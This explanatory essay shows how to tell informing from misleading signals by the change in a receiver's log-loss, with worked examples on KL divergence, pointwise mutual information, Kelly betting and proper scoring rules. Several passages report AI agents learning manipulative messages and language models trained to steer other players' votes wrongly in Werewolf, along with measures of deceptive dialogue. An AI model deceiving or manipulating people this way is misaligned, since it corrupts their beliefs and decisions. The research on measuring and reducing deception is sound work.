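# Telling informing from deceiving by the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs

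## Why the size of an influence does not show whether it informs

A signal is anything a sender does that a receiver can observe and learn from, such as a sentence, a prairie dog's alarm call or a large bet in poker. Signals can make the receiver's beliefs more or less accurate. One way to tell which a signal has done is to measure the accuracy of those beliefs before and after it and take the difference. Philosophers who study deception in animals and people use this method, as do researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems that talk to people or to one another. Its units come from information theory, the mathematics of transmitting messages, and its standards of accuracy come from formal epistemology, which studies belief using probability.

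Many measures of communication record only how much a signal changes the receiver. Computing them does not require knowing the truth, which makes them convenient but also means they cannot distinguish informing from misleading.

### Senders, receivers and credences

The usual model is the sender-receiver game, or signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. Fallis and Lewis describe its simplest version in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. The world is in one of several possible states. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and picks an act whose payoff depends on the state. Martínez points out in *Deception as Cooperation* that the parts of this game match information theory's source, encoder, channel and decoder one for one, so that theory's units also apply to the game.

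The receiver assigns each state a probability, called a credence, and the credences add up to 1. The credences held before the signal are the prior, and those held after it are the posterior. How far a signal should move them depends on how often senders use it in each state. In one of Fallis and Lewis's examples, two states are equally probable, and the sender uses a signal three quarters of the time in the first state and three eighths of the time in the second. The signal is twice as common in the first state, so a receiver who knows the sender's habits raises its credence in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. This change is the same size whichever state is true, but it moves the receiver toward the truth if the first state is true and away from it if the second is.

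With a credence of only 2/3, the receiver in the second case may not hold any outright false belief. Fallis and Lewis still count such a receiver as misled, because the credences have ended up further from the truth. A poker player who folds because a big bet raised a doubt is in the same position. Throughout, a signal "misleads" if it leaves the receiver's beliefs less accurate than some baseline, which for now is the prior. Deception requires something more, since people can mislead one another by accident.

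Accuracy can be measured by log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the credence the receiver gives to the true state. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A receiver who is certain of the truth has a loss of zero, one who gives it a credence of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one who gives it 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. The loss grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches zero. The accuracy gain is the log-loss before the signal minus the log-loss after it, so it is positive if the receiver moved toward the truth and negative if they moved away. Other rules for grading credences, such as the Brier rule, can disagree with log-loss when there are more than two states.

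### Measuring influence by divergence

An influence measure compares what the receiver believes or does with the signal and without it. A common tool for the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a receiver's credences it is

D(posterior ‖ prior) = sum over all states s of posterior(s) × log₂ [posterior(s) / prior(s)]

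The size of a signal's influence is the average, across states, of the logarithm of the new credence divided by the old one, with each state weighted by its new credence. It is zero if the signal changed no credences and positive otherwise.

Suppose a house has a garage, and a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that it does. One signal, perhaps a candid remark from the seller, raises this credence to 0.9. Another, perhaps a lie, lowers it to 0.1.

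| | Credence in the truth | KL divergence from the prior | Log-loss | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.5 | – | 1 bit | – |
| After the first signal | 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.152 bits | +0.848 bits |
| After the second signal | 0.1 | 0.531 bits | 3.322 bits | −2.322 bits |

The divergence is the same in both rows because it is the sum of the same two terms, 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.763 and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = −0.232. The larger term belongs to "garage" with the first signal and to "no garage" with the second, but the formula does not take into account which of these is true.

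A different divergence would not distinguish the two signals. Comparing the prior with the posterior, rather than the posterior with the prior, gives 0.737 bits for both, and adding up the absolute changes in credence gives 0.8 for both.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats each logarithm inside the sum, +0.848 and −2.322, as the information the signal carries in favour of one state. Martínez explains that the signal's whole content is then the list of these numbers for all the states. The accuracy gain is the number for the true state. The KL divergence averages all the numbers, weighted by the receiver's new credences, so it equals the accuracy gain that a receiver who trusts the posterior would now expect to have made. The buyer who believed the lie expects to have gained 0.531 bits, as the well-informed buyer does, but has actually lost 2.322 bits.

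The problem is that the influence measure ignores which state is true, not that it uses KL divergence. Fallis and Lewis note that KL divergence becomes the logarithmic rule for inaccuracy when it is measured from a distribution that gives the true state a probability of 1.

### Influence as a reward

In AI, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) made early use of such a measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error on a numerical reward, and they added a bonus to the usual reward for changing what other agents did. They computed the bonus for a message by using KL divergence to compare the other agent's probabilities for its next action given that message with its probabilities averaged over the messages the sender might have sent instead. A similar bonus covered influence through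 ordinary actions.

The experiments used two simulated games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents gather apples from a shared, limited supply. Groups trained with the bonus collected more apples in total. One agent in Cleanup began to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. This is a clear case of informing, and it earned a high influence score.

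Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, but argued that explicit messages avoid this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and because it learns only from its own success in the game, it will come to heed messages only if they help it. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers noted that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender of unreliable messages would lose its influence over time, and that this might not hold in a single encounter.

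Influential messages were informative in these games because the listeners kept learning and could stop listening. A lie that a listener believed once would have scored just as high. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described self-interested agents that learned to send manipulative messages, although nobody had trained them to be adversaries and they were programmed only to disregard the other agents' rewards.

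Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two things that researchers had conflated. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or is about to do. "Positive listening" means that the messages alter another agent's beliefs or behaviour. In simple matrix games, they found positive signaling without positive listening. The messages predicted the sender's next move but had no effect on other agents. To detect listening directly, they proposed measuring the "causal influence of communication", which is based on the statistical dependence of one agent's action on another's message.

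This was an improvement, but a liar can pass both tests. Suppose a seller says "garage" exactly when there is none, and "no garage" exactly when there is one. The messages depend perfectly on whether there is a garage. If the buyer takes them at face value and acts on them, the buyer is listening too, but is wrong every time.

### Scores based on actions

Researchers often score actions rather than beliefs because they can observe actions but have to elicit or infer beliefs. The arithmetic is the same as in the garage example. If a buyer would have visited the house with probability 1/2 and now visits with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the buyer's action distribution has changed by 0.531 bits in either case.

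Such a score can reward misleading the receiver, as recent work with language models shows. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play games of hidden roles. In One Night Werewolf, the trained model played the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. The model was rewarded when the other players voted for a target it had chosen and not for the Werewolf, so a high score meant that it had steered them wrong. Training raised the share of votes for the target by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and by 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller gains for three other models. In Avalon, the other agents voted on a proposed team without the model's message and then again with it. The reward depended on the outcome of the second vote and on how far votes had shifted in the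 desired direction. All five models improved, but the score alone does not show whether they steered the other agents right or wrong.

Influencing others without accurate beliefs can also hurt the influencer's own side. Zhang and colleagues prompted players on the good side of Werewolf to plan their effect on others, but not to track who probably held which role. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, while prompting for both raised it to 34%. Their explanation is that better coordination can amplify a mistaken suspicion. Influence planning alone helped Qwen2.5-7B, however, raising its win rate from 24% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues still warn that rewarding persuasion may increase influence without making the resulting beliefs more accurate.

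Actions bring a further difficulty because very different beliefs can lead to the same act. In an example from Fallis and Lewis, the females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability. A male must choose whether to mate on land, in the water or on the beach. Land is worth 10 to him with a terrestrial female, the water is worth 10 with an amphibious or aquatic one, and the beach is worth 8 with a terrestrial or amphibious one. Any other match is worth nothing. With no signal, his best choice is the water.

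Now suppose the female is amphibious. One of her signals, in effect "I am amphibious", raises his credence in the truth from 1/3 to 7/9. Another, in effect "I am terrestrial", lowers it to 2/9 and puts the remaining 7/9 on the wrong type. After either signal the beach is his best choice, with an expected payoff of 8 against about 7.8 for the next best. Both signals therefore move him from the water to the beach, so a score based on his act is the same for both. Measured by log-loss, the accuracy of his beliefs improves by 1.22 bits after the true signal and worsens by 0.58 bits after the false one.

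### What changes when the truth is in the score

Anyone who knows the true state can easily tell whether an influence moved the receiver's beliefs toward it or away from it. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a question with another model's message and again with the message removed or scrambled, then compared the log-probabilities it gave to the candidate answers. This comparison measures only influence, but they then used the known answer to separate corrections from errors. For Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 1.20% did the reverse. On average, the messages improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy and lowered Gemma-3-4B's.

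*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a score that ignores the direction of belief changes can mislead. A seller truthfully answers a buyer's questions about five features of a house. The buyer starts with wrong beliefs about two of the features and ends with none. Deceptive regret, an existing measure, adds up the changes in the buyer's beliefs whatever their direction. It averages 2 per turn here, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5 for this task, so it rates the honest seller as rather deceptive. The paper's proposed measure counts movement toward the truth as negative, and gives −0.667.

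They also asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The directed measure correlated with these ratings at 0.788 and the undirected measure at 0.738. The gap is small for a sample of that size, and the example of the honest seller is the better argument.

### Three questions for any accuracy score

A score must refer to the truth, but that leaves open how to treat partial truths. Suppose the amphibious female's signal amounts to "I am either terrestrial or amphibious". The male's credence that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does his credence in the falsehood that she is terrestrial, while his credence in the third possibility falls to zero. Under Skyrms's definition, this signal is misleading because it raises the probability of a false state. Fallis and Lewis compare it to turning over one of three cups and finding no ball, which surely teaches the player something.

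True statements can also mislead. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. In another of their examples, the seller of a small house with many bedrooms falsely calls it big, and the buyer's estimate of the number of bedrooms improves. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can also change a decision, even when every disclosed fact is true. Anyone designing a score has to decide which of the receiver's beliefs count and how much of the receiver's own guesswork to attribute to the sender.

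In every case so far, somebody knew the truth, whether that was a list of the house's features, the hidden roles in a game or the correct answer to a test question. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) deals with an overseer who does not know the truth and cannot check the reports of AI agents, but must still tell honest reports from strategic manipulation.

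## Computing the change in log-loss

If someone knows the true state, scoring a signal takes one division and one logarithm. Let x be the true state, q₀(x) the receiver's credence in it before the signal, and q₁(x) the credence after it. The difference between the two log-losses then simplifies to

accuracy gain = log₂ [q₁(x) / q₀(x)]

The change in log-loss depends only on the ratio between the receiver's credences in the truth before and after the signal. If the signal doubles that credence, the receiver gains 1 bit, whether the credence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.001 to 0.002. If the signal halves it, the receiver loses 1 bit. A receiver who is already nearly right can gain only a little more, but there is no limit to how much they can lose. With a credence of 0.9 in the truth, for example, they can gain at most another 0.152 bits.

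Gains from successive signals add up because the intermediate credences cancel. Suppose the buyer in the garage example believes the lie, and their credence drops from 0.5 to 0.1. They then see a photograph of the garage, and it rises to 0.9. The buyer loses 2.322 bits from the lie and gains 3.170 from the photograph, for a total gain of 0.848 bits, the same as if the seller had made the candid remark at the start. We can therefore score a whole conversation from its first and last credences, and divide that score among the turns if we measure the credence at each one.

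AI researchers often use "information gain" to mean something different, the fall in the receiver's uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is the log-loss that receivers expect if they trust their own credences. A buyer with a credence of 0.5 in the garage has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.469 bits at a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1, so the lie reduces the buyer's uncertainty as much as the candid remark does. Entropy can also rise as beliefs become more accurate. If the photograph had only brought the deceived buyer back from 0.1 to 0.5, the buyer's log-loss would have fallen by 2.322 bits, but the buyer would have become more uncertain.

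Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* when training language models to look up documents before answering questions. They define information gain as a fall in entropy, but point out that this measure can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. They therefore reward the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the accuracy gain. To estimate the model's credences, they sample several answers with the documents and several without, then group answers that imply one another, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein".

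### Pointwise mutual information

The accuracy gain is computed from the receiver's actual credences, however the receiver arrived at them. The credences the receiver should have depend on the sender's habits. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an inspector says "safe" whenever it is safe and half the time when it is not. Of every four bridges, the inspector calls three "safe" on average, and two of those three are. A receiver who knows this should respond to "safe" with a credence of 2/3 that the bridge is safe. After hearing "unsafe", the receiver should be certain that the bridge is unsafe, because the inspector never says "unsafe" about a safe bridge.

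Let p stand for the actual frequencies and y for the message. The pointwise mutual information between the message and the state is

i(x; y) = log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)] = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

where p(x|y) is the frequency of the state among cases with that message, and p(y|x) is the frequency of the message among cases with that state. If the receiver's prior is p(x) and the posterior is p(x|y), the first expression is the accuracy gain. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, notes that Skyrms's measure of the information a signal carries about a state is the same quantity.

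The two expressions are equal by Bayes' rule, and the one on the right is often easier to use. It compares how often the sender uses a message in the true state with how often the sender uses it overall. A message misleads a correct receiver exactly when the first frequency is lower. The inspector calls half of the unsafe bridges "safe" and three quarters of all bridges "safe", so a false "safe" gives log₂ (0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits.

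Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this equivalence to train a language model to ask clarifying questions when customers give vague instructions. The true state is what the customer wants. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to a written statement of that goal before and after the customer answers a question, and reward the model with the change in log-probability per token. They show that, apart from the averaging over length, this reward is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the goal. The reward is zero if the model asks no questions.

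The score depends on the answer as well as the question. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated customer revealed the goal in response to any question, the model could collect the reward without learning to ask good questions. So they switched to a stricter simulated customer who disclosed details only when asked something specific and relevant.

They also tried rewarding the log-probability after the exchange without subtracting the one before. The average success rate on test tasks was 12.8%, against 17.8% with the full reward and 15.4% with no clarifying questions. This is weak evidence, because the test sets had 115 and 50 tasks, so the gap between the two rewards comes to three or four tasks in each. Their training method also compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation and subtracts the group's average reward from each question's reward. The log-probability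 before the exchange is the same for the whole group, so subtracting it should make no difference. The log-loss afterwards is enough to rank signals sent to the same receiver at the same moment. The subtraction matters for telling whether a signal informed or misled, and for comparing receivers who started with different beliefs.

### Informative and misinformative exclusions

A receiver who hears "safe" can rule out every case in which the inspector would have said "unsafe". Conditioning on the message means deleting those cases and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, divide the deleted probability into an "informative exclusion", which belonged to false states, and a "misinformative exclusion", which belonged to the true state. An informative exclusion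 alone always raises the receiver's credence in the true state, and a misinformative exclusion alone always lowers it. Most messages involve both, and the gain is positive when the message removes a larger share of the false states' probability than of the true state's.

Finn and Lizier asked whether the gain could be split into a positive part for the informative exclusions and a negative part for the misinformative ones. They laid down four requirements. The gain must be the difference between two non-negative parts. The parts must respond in the right direction to the size of the exclusions. An event must not misinform about itself, and each part must add up over successive messages. They proved that only one split satisfies all four:

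i(x; y) = h(y) − h(y|x)

h(y) = −log₂ p(y)

h(y|x) = −log₂ p(y|x)

A companion paper, *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018), calls h(y) the "specificity" of the message and h(y|x) its "ambiguity". Specificity is high when the sender rarely uses the message, since hearing it then rules out a lot. Ambiguity is high when the sender rarely uses the message in the true state. For the inspector, the numbers are as follows.

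| Bridge | Message | Frequency | Correct credence in the truth | h(y) | h(y\|x) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.415 | 0 | +0.415 bits |
| Unsafe | "safe" | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.415 | 1 | −0.585 bits |
| Unsafe | "unsafe" | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 bit |

In the middle row, the message "safe" rules out only the possibility that the bridge is unsafe and the inspector says so. Since the bridge is in fact unsafe, this exclusion is entirely misinformative. The 0.415 bits therefore don't measure an informative exclusion, so the message does not contain 0.415 bits of truth and 1 bit of falsehood. Finn and Lizier acknowledge that their positive part depends on the total amount excluded, both informative and misinformative. They interpret it as the message's potential to inform, before the ambiguity is subtracted.

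The split also depends on facts about the sender that don't affect what the receiver ends up believing. A more reticent inspector might say "safe" about half of the safe bridges and a quarter of the unsafe ones, and otherwise say nothing. "Safe" would still justify a credence of 2/3, and the receiver would still gain 0.415 bits from a true "safe", but the two parts would be 1.415 and 1 instead of 0.415 and 0. Finn and Lizier give an example with these same values. The difference matters to them because they want to tell whether two sources provide the same information or merely the same amount. The net figure is enough for scoring how accurate the receiver has become.

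The net figure also does not depend on how the receiver's probability was spread over the false states, because log-loss uses only the probability assigned to the true state. Some other scoring rules do take that spread into account.

### Judging the change from any standpoint

So far the score has assumed certainty about the true state. The same calculation works for anyone who has only probabilities. Let r be a reference distribution, meaning the probabilities that stand in for the truth, and let s run over the possible states. By the lights of r, the expected gain is the average of the gains in each state:

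expected gain = sum over all states s of r(s) × log₂ [q₁(s) / q₀(s)]

Inside the logarithm, multiply and divide by r(s). It becomes log₂ [r(s)/q₀(s)] − log₂ [r(s)/q₁(s)], and averaging each piece over r gives a KL divergence. Therefore

expected gain = D(r ‖ q₀) − D(r ‖ q₁)

The first divergence is the distance from the reference r to the prior, and the second is the distance from r to the posterior. A signal counts as informative if it moves the receiver's credences closer to r.

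If r assigns probability 1 to the true state, each divergence reduces to a log-loss and the formula gives the basic accuracy gain. If r is the receiver's own posterior, the second divergence is zero and the formula reduces to the influence measure, D(q₁ ‖ q₀). This is never negative, so every receiver, including the buyer who believed the lie, expects to have been informed. Asking people whether a message made their beliefs more accurate is therefore a poor way to find out, because no one who answers according to their current credences will report a loss.

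If the expectation is instead taken under the prior, so that r = q₀, the expected gain is −D(q₀ ‖ q₁), which is never positive. A buyer who starts at 0.5 and is told only "you will soon believe 0.9", without evidence, should expect to lose 0.737 bits, and the same is true of a move to 0.1. This expected loss applies to one particular change of belief, and a buyer who is about to hear from an inspector whose habits they know can expect to gain.

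The reference probabilities r can also be a third party's. An observer who gives the garage a probability of 0.7 will calculate that the buyer's move from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected log-loss by 0.103 bits. The buyer moved in the direction the observer thinks right, but went far enough past 0.7 to outweigh the improvement. Choosing r when nobody knows the truth is a separate problem.

### Averaging over many signals

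A single score says little about a sender, since even a careful and honest one will sometimes be wrong. To score the sender's signals in general, apply the identity to each message in turn. For message y, the right reference is p(x|y), the actual frequency of each state when the sender sends that message. The gain for that message is then D(p(x|y) ‖ q₀) − D(p(x|y) ‖ q₁). Averaging over the messages, in proportion to how often the sender sends them, gives

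average gain = I(X; Y) + D(p(x) ‖ q₀) − average of D(p(x|y) ‖ q₁)

The term I(X; Y) is the mutual information between states and messages, the average of the pointwise values. This term and the next come from splitting log₂ [p(x|y)/q₀(x)] into log₂ [p(x|y)/p(x)] plus log₂ [p(x)/q₀(x)]. The average gain is the information in the messages, plus the error in the receiver's prior, minus the average error in the receiver's posteriors. A bad prior raises the average gain because it leaves the receiver more to learn.

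Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives a closely related result for forecasts in a different way. The average penalty on a series of forecasts equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus a term for how much the forecasts discriminate between cases, plus a term for how far they stray from the observed frequencies. This decomposition holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. With log-loss, the uncertainty is an entropy and the other two terms are averages of KL divergences. The uncertainty cancels when we subtract the penalty after the signal from the penalty before it.

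*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates two sources of error in the posteriors. One is miscalibration, where the receiver's credences do not match how often things turn out true. The other is information the receiver discards by treating different cases alike. For example, a receiver who ignores the inspector and stays at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all bridges are safe. But this receiver gains nothing, because it discards all of the information in the messages, which is 0.311 bits on average.

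If the prior and the posteriors are both correct, the two error terms are zero and the average gain is I(X; Y), which is never negative. A receiver with a correct prior and a correct model of the sender can therefore be misled by some messages, but not on average. For the inspector's messages, the average gain is ½ × 0.415 − ¼ × 0.585 + ¼ × 1 = 0.311 bits, even though a quarter of the messages are false. Finn and Lizier use "misinformation" for cases where typically helpful information turns out to mislead, and warn against confusing it with disinformation, which is intentional.

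The guarantee also holds within each message and within each state. A correct receiver who hears "safe" gains 0.082 bits on average, because the message is true twice as often as it is false. For unsafe bridges, where all the false statements occur, the receiver loses 0.585 bits half the time and gains 1 bit the other half, an average gain of 0.208 bits. The average gain in a given state is the KL divergence between how often the sender uses each message in that state and how often the sender uses it overall. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* attributes this quantity to the information theorist Robert Fano and notes that neuroscientists use it to study how nerve cells respond to stimuli.

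A receiver who knows the inspector's habits and applies Bayes' rule cannot lose accuracy on average in any state, even if the prior is wrong. The gain from a message is log₂ [p(y|x)/q(y)], where q(y) is how often the receiver expects to hear it. Averaged over the messages sent in any one state, this is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. For example, a receiver who starts with a credence of only 0.2 that the bridge is safe gains 0.383 bits on average, more than the receiver with the correct prior, and gains 0.029 bits even on the unsafe bridges. A sender can therefore mislead a receiver on average in some state only if the receiver is mistaken about the sender or fails to update properly.

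However, a correct model of the sender is a lot to require of the receiver. The receiver must know how often this sender says each thing in each state, and has no chance to learn this about a stranger or a sender who has just changed tactics. A credulous receiver instead takes each message literally and gives a credence of 0.99 to whatever the inspector says. The inspector is right three times out of four, and each time the receiver gains 0.986 bits. When the inspector is wrong, the receiver's credence in the truth falls to 0.01, and the receiver loses 5.644 bits. The average is a loss of 0.672 bits, which in the formula is 0.311 bits of information in the messages minus 0.983 bits of error in the posteriors.

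The same inspector thus informs one receiver and misleads another, so an average gain describes a sender and a receiver together. Among receivers who give the same credence to whatever the inspector says, the best credence is 0.75, the share of the inspector's statements that are true. It gains 0.189 bits on average, less than the 0.311 available, because such a receiver trusts "unsafe" no more than "safe", even though "unsafe" is always right. Lower credence shrinks the gain, which reaches zero at 0.5, while overconfidence turns it into a loss once credence exceeds about 0.92. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, find the same pattern in a model of people who invest based on private signals. Returns fall to zero at two levels of trust, one where the investor ignores the signal and one where the investor relies on it too heavily.

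Some published averages miss this. Freeborn weights the messages by their true frequencies, because an agent may be wrong about how often each one occurs. But the formula keeps the agent's own credences about the states, so each message still contributes D(q₁ ‖ q₀), which cannot be negative. The formula would give the credulous receiver a gain of 0.919 bits per message. If the posteriors are right, the result agrees with the true average gain, so the formula is safe to use on agents that have already learned to understand each other, but it cannot detect when they have not.

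### The gain as a bettor's winnings

The accuracy gain can be interpreted as the growth of a bettor's wealth. Imagine a bookmaker who sets odds from the receiver's prior, paying 1/q₀(s) dollars for each dollar staked on state s if s is true. The receiver hears the signal and then bets all their money, staking a fraction q₁(s) on each state s. Only the stake on the true state x pays, so the receiver's wealth is multiplied by q₁(x)/q₀(x). The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the accuracy gain in bits. A true "safe" multiplies the correct receiver's wealth by 4/3, a false "safe" multiplies it by 2/3, and "unsafe" doubles it.

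*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) uses this setting. Communication theory had given mutual information a practical meaning only for suitably coded messages, as the rate at which they could be sent through a noisy channel almost without error. Kelly wanted a meaning that did not require a code, which we also need for alarm calls and sales talk. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire transmits without error, the gambler can double his money on every game, a growth rate of 1 bit per game.

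If the wire sometimes errs, staking everything on the reported winner still gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler loses everything at the first error. Kelly showed that wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler divides his stake among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the report. At fair odds, where the payouts match the true frequencies, the growth rate equals the mutual information. A wire that is right three quarters of the time yields 0.189 bits per game, the same amount that the inspector's word yields for the receiver who gives it a credence of 0.75.

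Kelly also considered odds that do not match the true frequencies, and found that any such discrepancy helps the gambler. This gain corresponds to the term for the error in the prior, because the bookmaker's odds serve as the prior here. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, write the growth rate as the bookmaker's KL divergence from the true probabilities minus the gambler's, which is the previous section's identity applied to betting. They use it to explain why some bacteria lie dormant while their genetically identical neighbours grow: the population is hedging between a future with antibiotics and one without.

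The correct receiver's 0.311 bits correspond to wealth that grows by about 24% per bridge in the long run, while the credulous receiver's wealth shrinks by about 37% per bridge. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, apply the same equivalence to weather forecasts. *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with Weather Roulette* expresses a forecast's skill as an effective daily interest rate, for people who find bits hard to picture.

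This interpretation assumes that the bookmaker takes no cut. Otherwise the gambler should sometimes hold money back, and the equality with the accuracy gain no longer holds. More importantly, the interpretation assumes that the gambler reinvests the winnings. The credulous receiver's wealth is multiplied by 1.98 three times out of four and by 0.02 the fourth time, so its expected value rises by 49% per bridge, against 33% for the correct receiver. A few very lucky runs produce that average, and almost everyone who keeps reinvesting this way for long loses nearly everything. But someone who bets a fresh dollar each time and sets the winnings aside would do better to bet like the credulous receiver.

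Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, not because of any view about what money is worth to the gambler. He wrote that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. The severe penalty for confident error therefore suits receivers whose mistakes compound, but it needs some other justification for others.

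## Choosing a measure of accuracy

Log-loss is one of many ways to judge whether a signal moved the receiver toward the truth. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms used a test that requires no scoring. It classifies a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Skyrms called misinformation deception only if the sender also benefited. With two states, one probability can rise only if the other falls, so the test always gives the same result as log-loss. With three or more, a signal can raise the probabilities of both the true state and a false one, and the test then classifies it as misinformation.

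Fallis and Lewis's main objection to this test is a shell game, in which an object is hidden under one of three cups. When the player finds the third cup empty, the player's credences go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and the player is now more confident than before that the object is under it, so by Skyrms's test the player has received misinformation. The same happens whenever evidence rules out one false state among three or more, because that state's credence is spread over the remaining states, at least one of which is false.

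The test also gives strange results over a sequence of signals. Suppose the first of three states is true, and evidence moves a receiver's credences from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation by Skyrms's test, because credence in the false second state has risen. More evidence then moves the credences to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is misinformation again, because credence in the false third state has risen. But the two steps together raise credence in the truth and lower it in both falsehoods, so the combined change is not misinformation by the test. Evidence that reversed the first step would count as misinformation too, even though the first step itself did.

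Skyrms used the test to argue, against Kant, that every signal in a stable population could deceive. Fallis (2015) replied in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* that these signals only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been. Each one rules out a false state, as the empty cup does.

Fallis and Lewis would replace the test with the definition used so far, on which a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate. If we measure accuracy by log-loss, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* adopts this version. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of measure open because formal epistemologists disagree about it.

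### The log, Brier and spherical rules

Three rules dominate the literature. Let x be the true state and q(s) the receiver's credence in state s.

log-loss = −log₂ q(x)

Brier penalty = [1 − q(x)]² + sum over false states s of q(s)²

spherical penalty = 1 − q(x) / √(sum over all states s of q(s)²)

All three penalties are zero for a receiver who is certain of the truth. The Brier penalty is the squared distance between the credences and the truth, where the true state counts as 1 and each false state as 0. It cannot exceed 2. The spherical penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one representing the credences and the other pointing at the truth. It cannot exceed 1.

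In the shell game, accuracy improves under all three rules. Revealing the empty cup lowers the log-loss from 1.585 bits to 1, the Brier penalty from 0.667 to 0.5 and the spherical penalty from 0.423 to 0.293. Both steps of the sequence above are also improvements under these rules.

### Strict propriety

All three rules are strictly proper, which means that people who calculate their expected penalty from their own credences always find it lowest for those same credences. Some natural measures lack this property. One is the sum of the plain distances between the credences and the truth, without squaring. Take a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain who is considering a report of r. The penalty is 2(1 − r) if it rains and 2r if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is

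0.7 × 2(1 − r) + 0.3 × 2r = 1.4 − 0.8r

This keeps falling as r rises, so the forecaster does best to claim certainty. With the Brier rule, the expected penalty is

0.7 × 2(1 − r)² + 0.3 × 2r² = 0.42 + 2(r − 0.7)²

which is lowest at r = 0.7.

An improper rule would give senders credit for exaggerating. Suppose a salesman, without offering evidence, raises buyers' credence from 0.7 to 1 in claims that are true 70% of the time. The buyers' average penalty falls from 0.84 to 0.6 by plain distance, so he seems to have informed them, but it rises from 0.42 to 0.6 by the Brier rule. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives a starker case, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. By plain distance, a person who gives each colour a credence of zero is more accurate than one who gives each 1/3, whichever ball is drawn.

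Propriety matters mainly when we average penalties over cases. The square root of the Brier penalty, for example, is improper, but for any given true state it ranks any two sets of credences in the same order as the Brier penalty does. The two rankings can differ only when we average over cases.

Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, so requiring propriety still leaves a wide choice. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditioning on the evidence minimizes expected inaccuracy under all of them. A receiver with a correct prior and a correct model of the sender is therefore not misled on average under any of these rules, not just log-loss. The rules can give different results for individual signals, and for receivers who respond badly to signals.

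### When ruling out a falsehood counts as a loss

The best-known disagreement comes from Lewis and Fallis's *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021). Tom has committed a murder, but a detective knows only that Tom, Dick or Harry did it, and gives them credences of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. An alibi then clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0.

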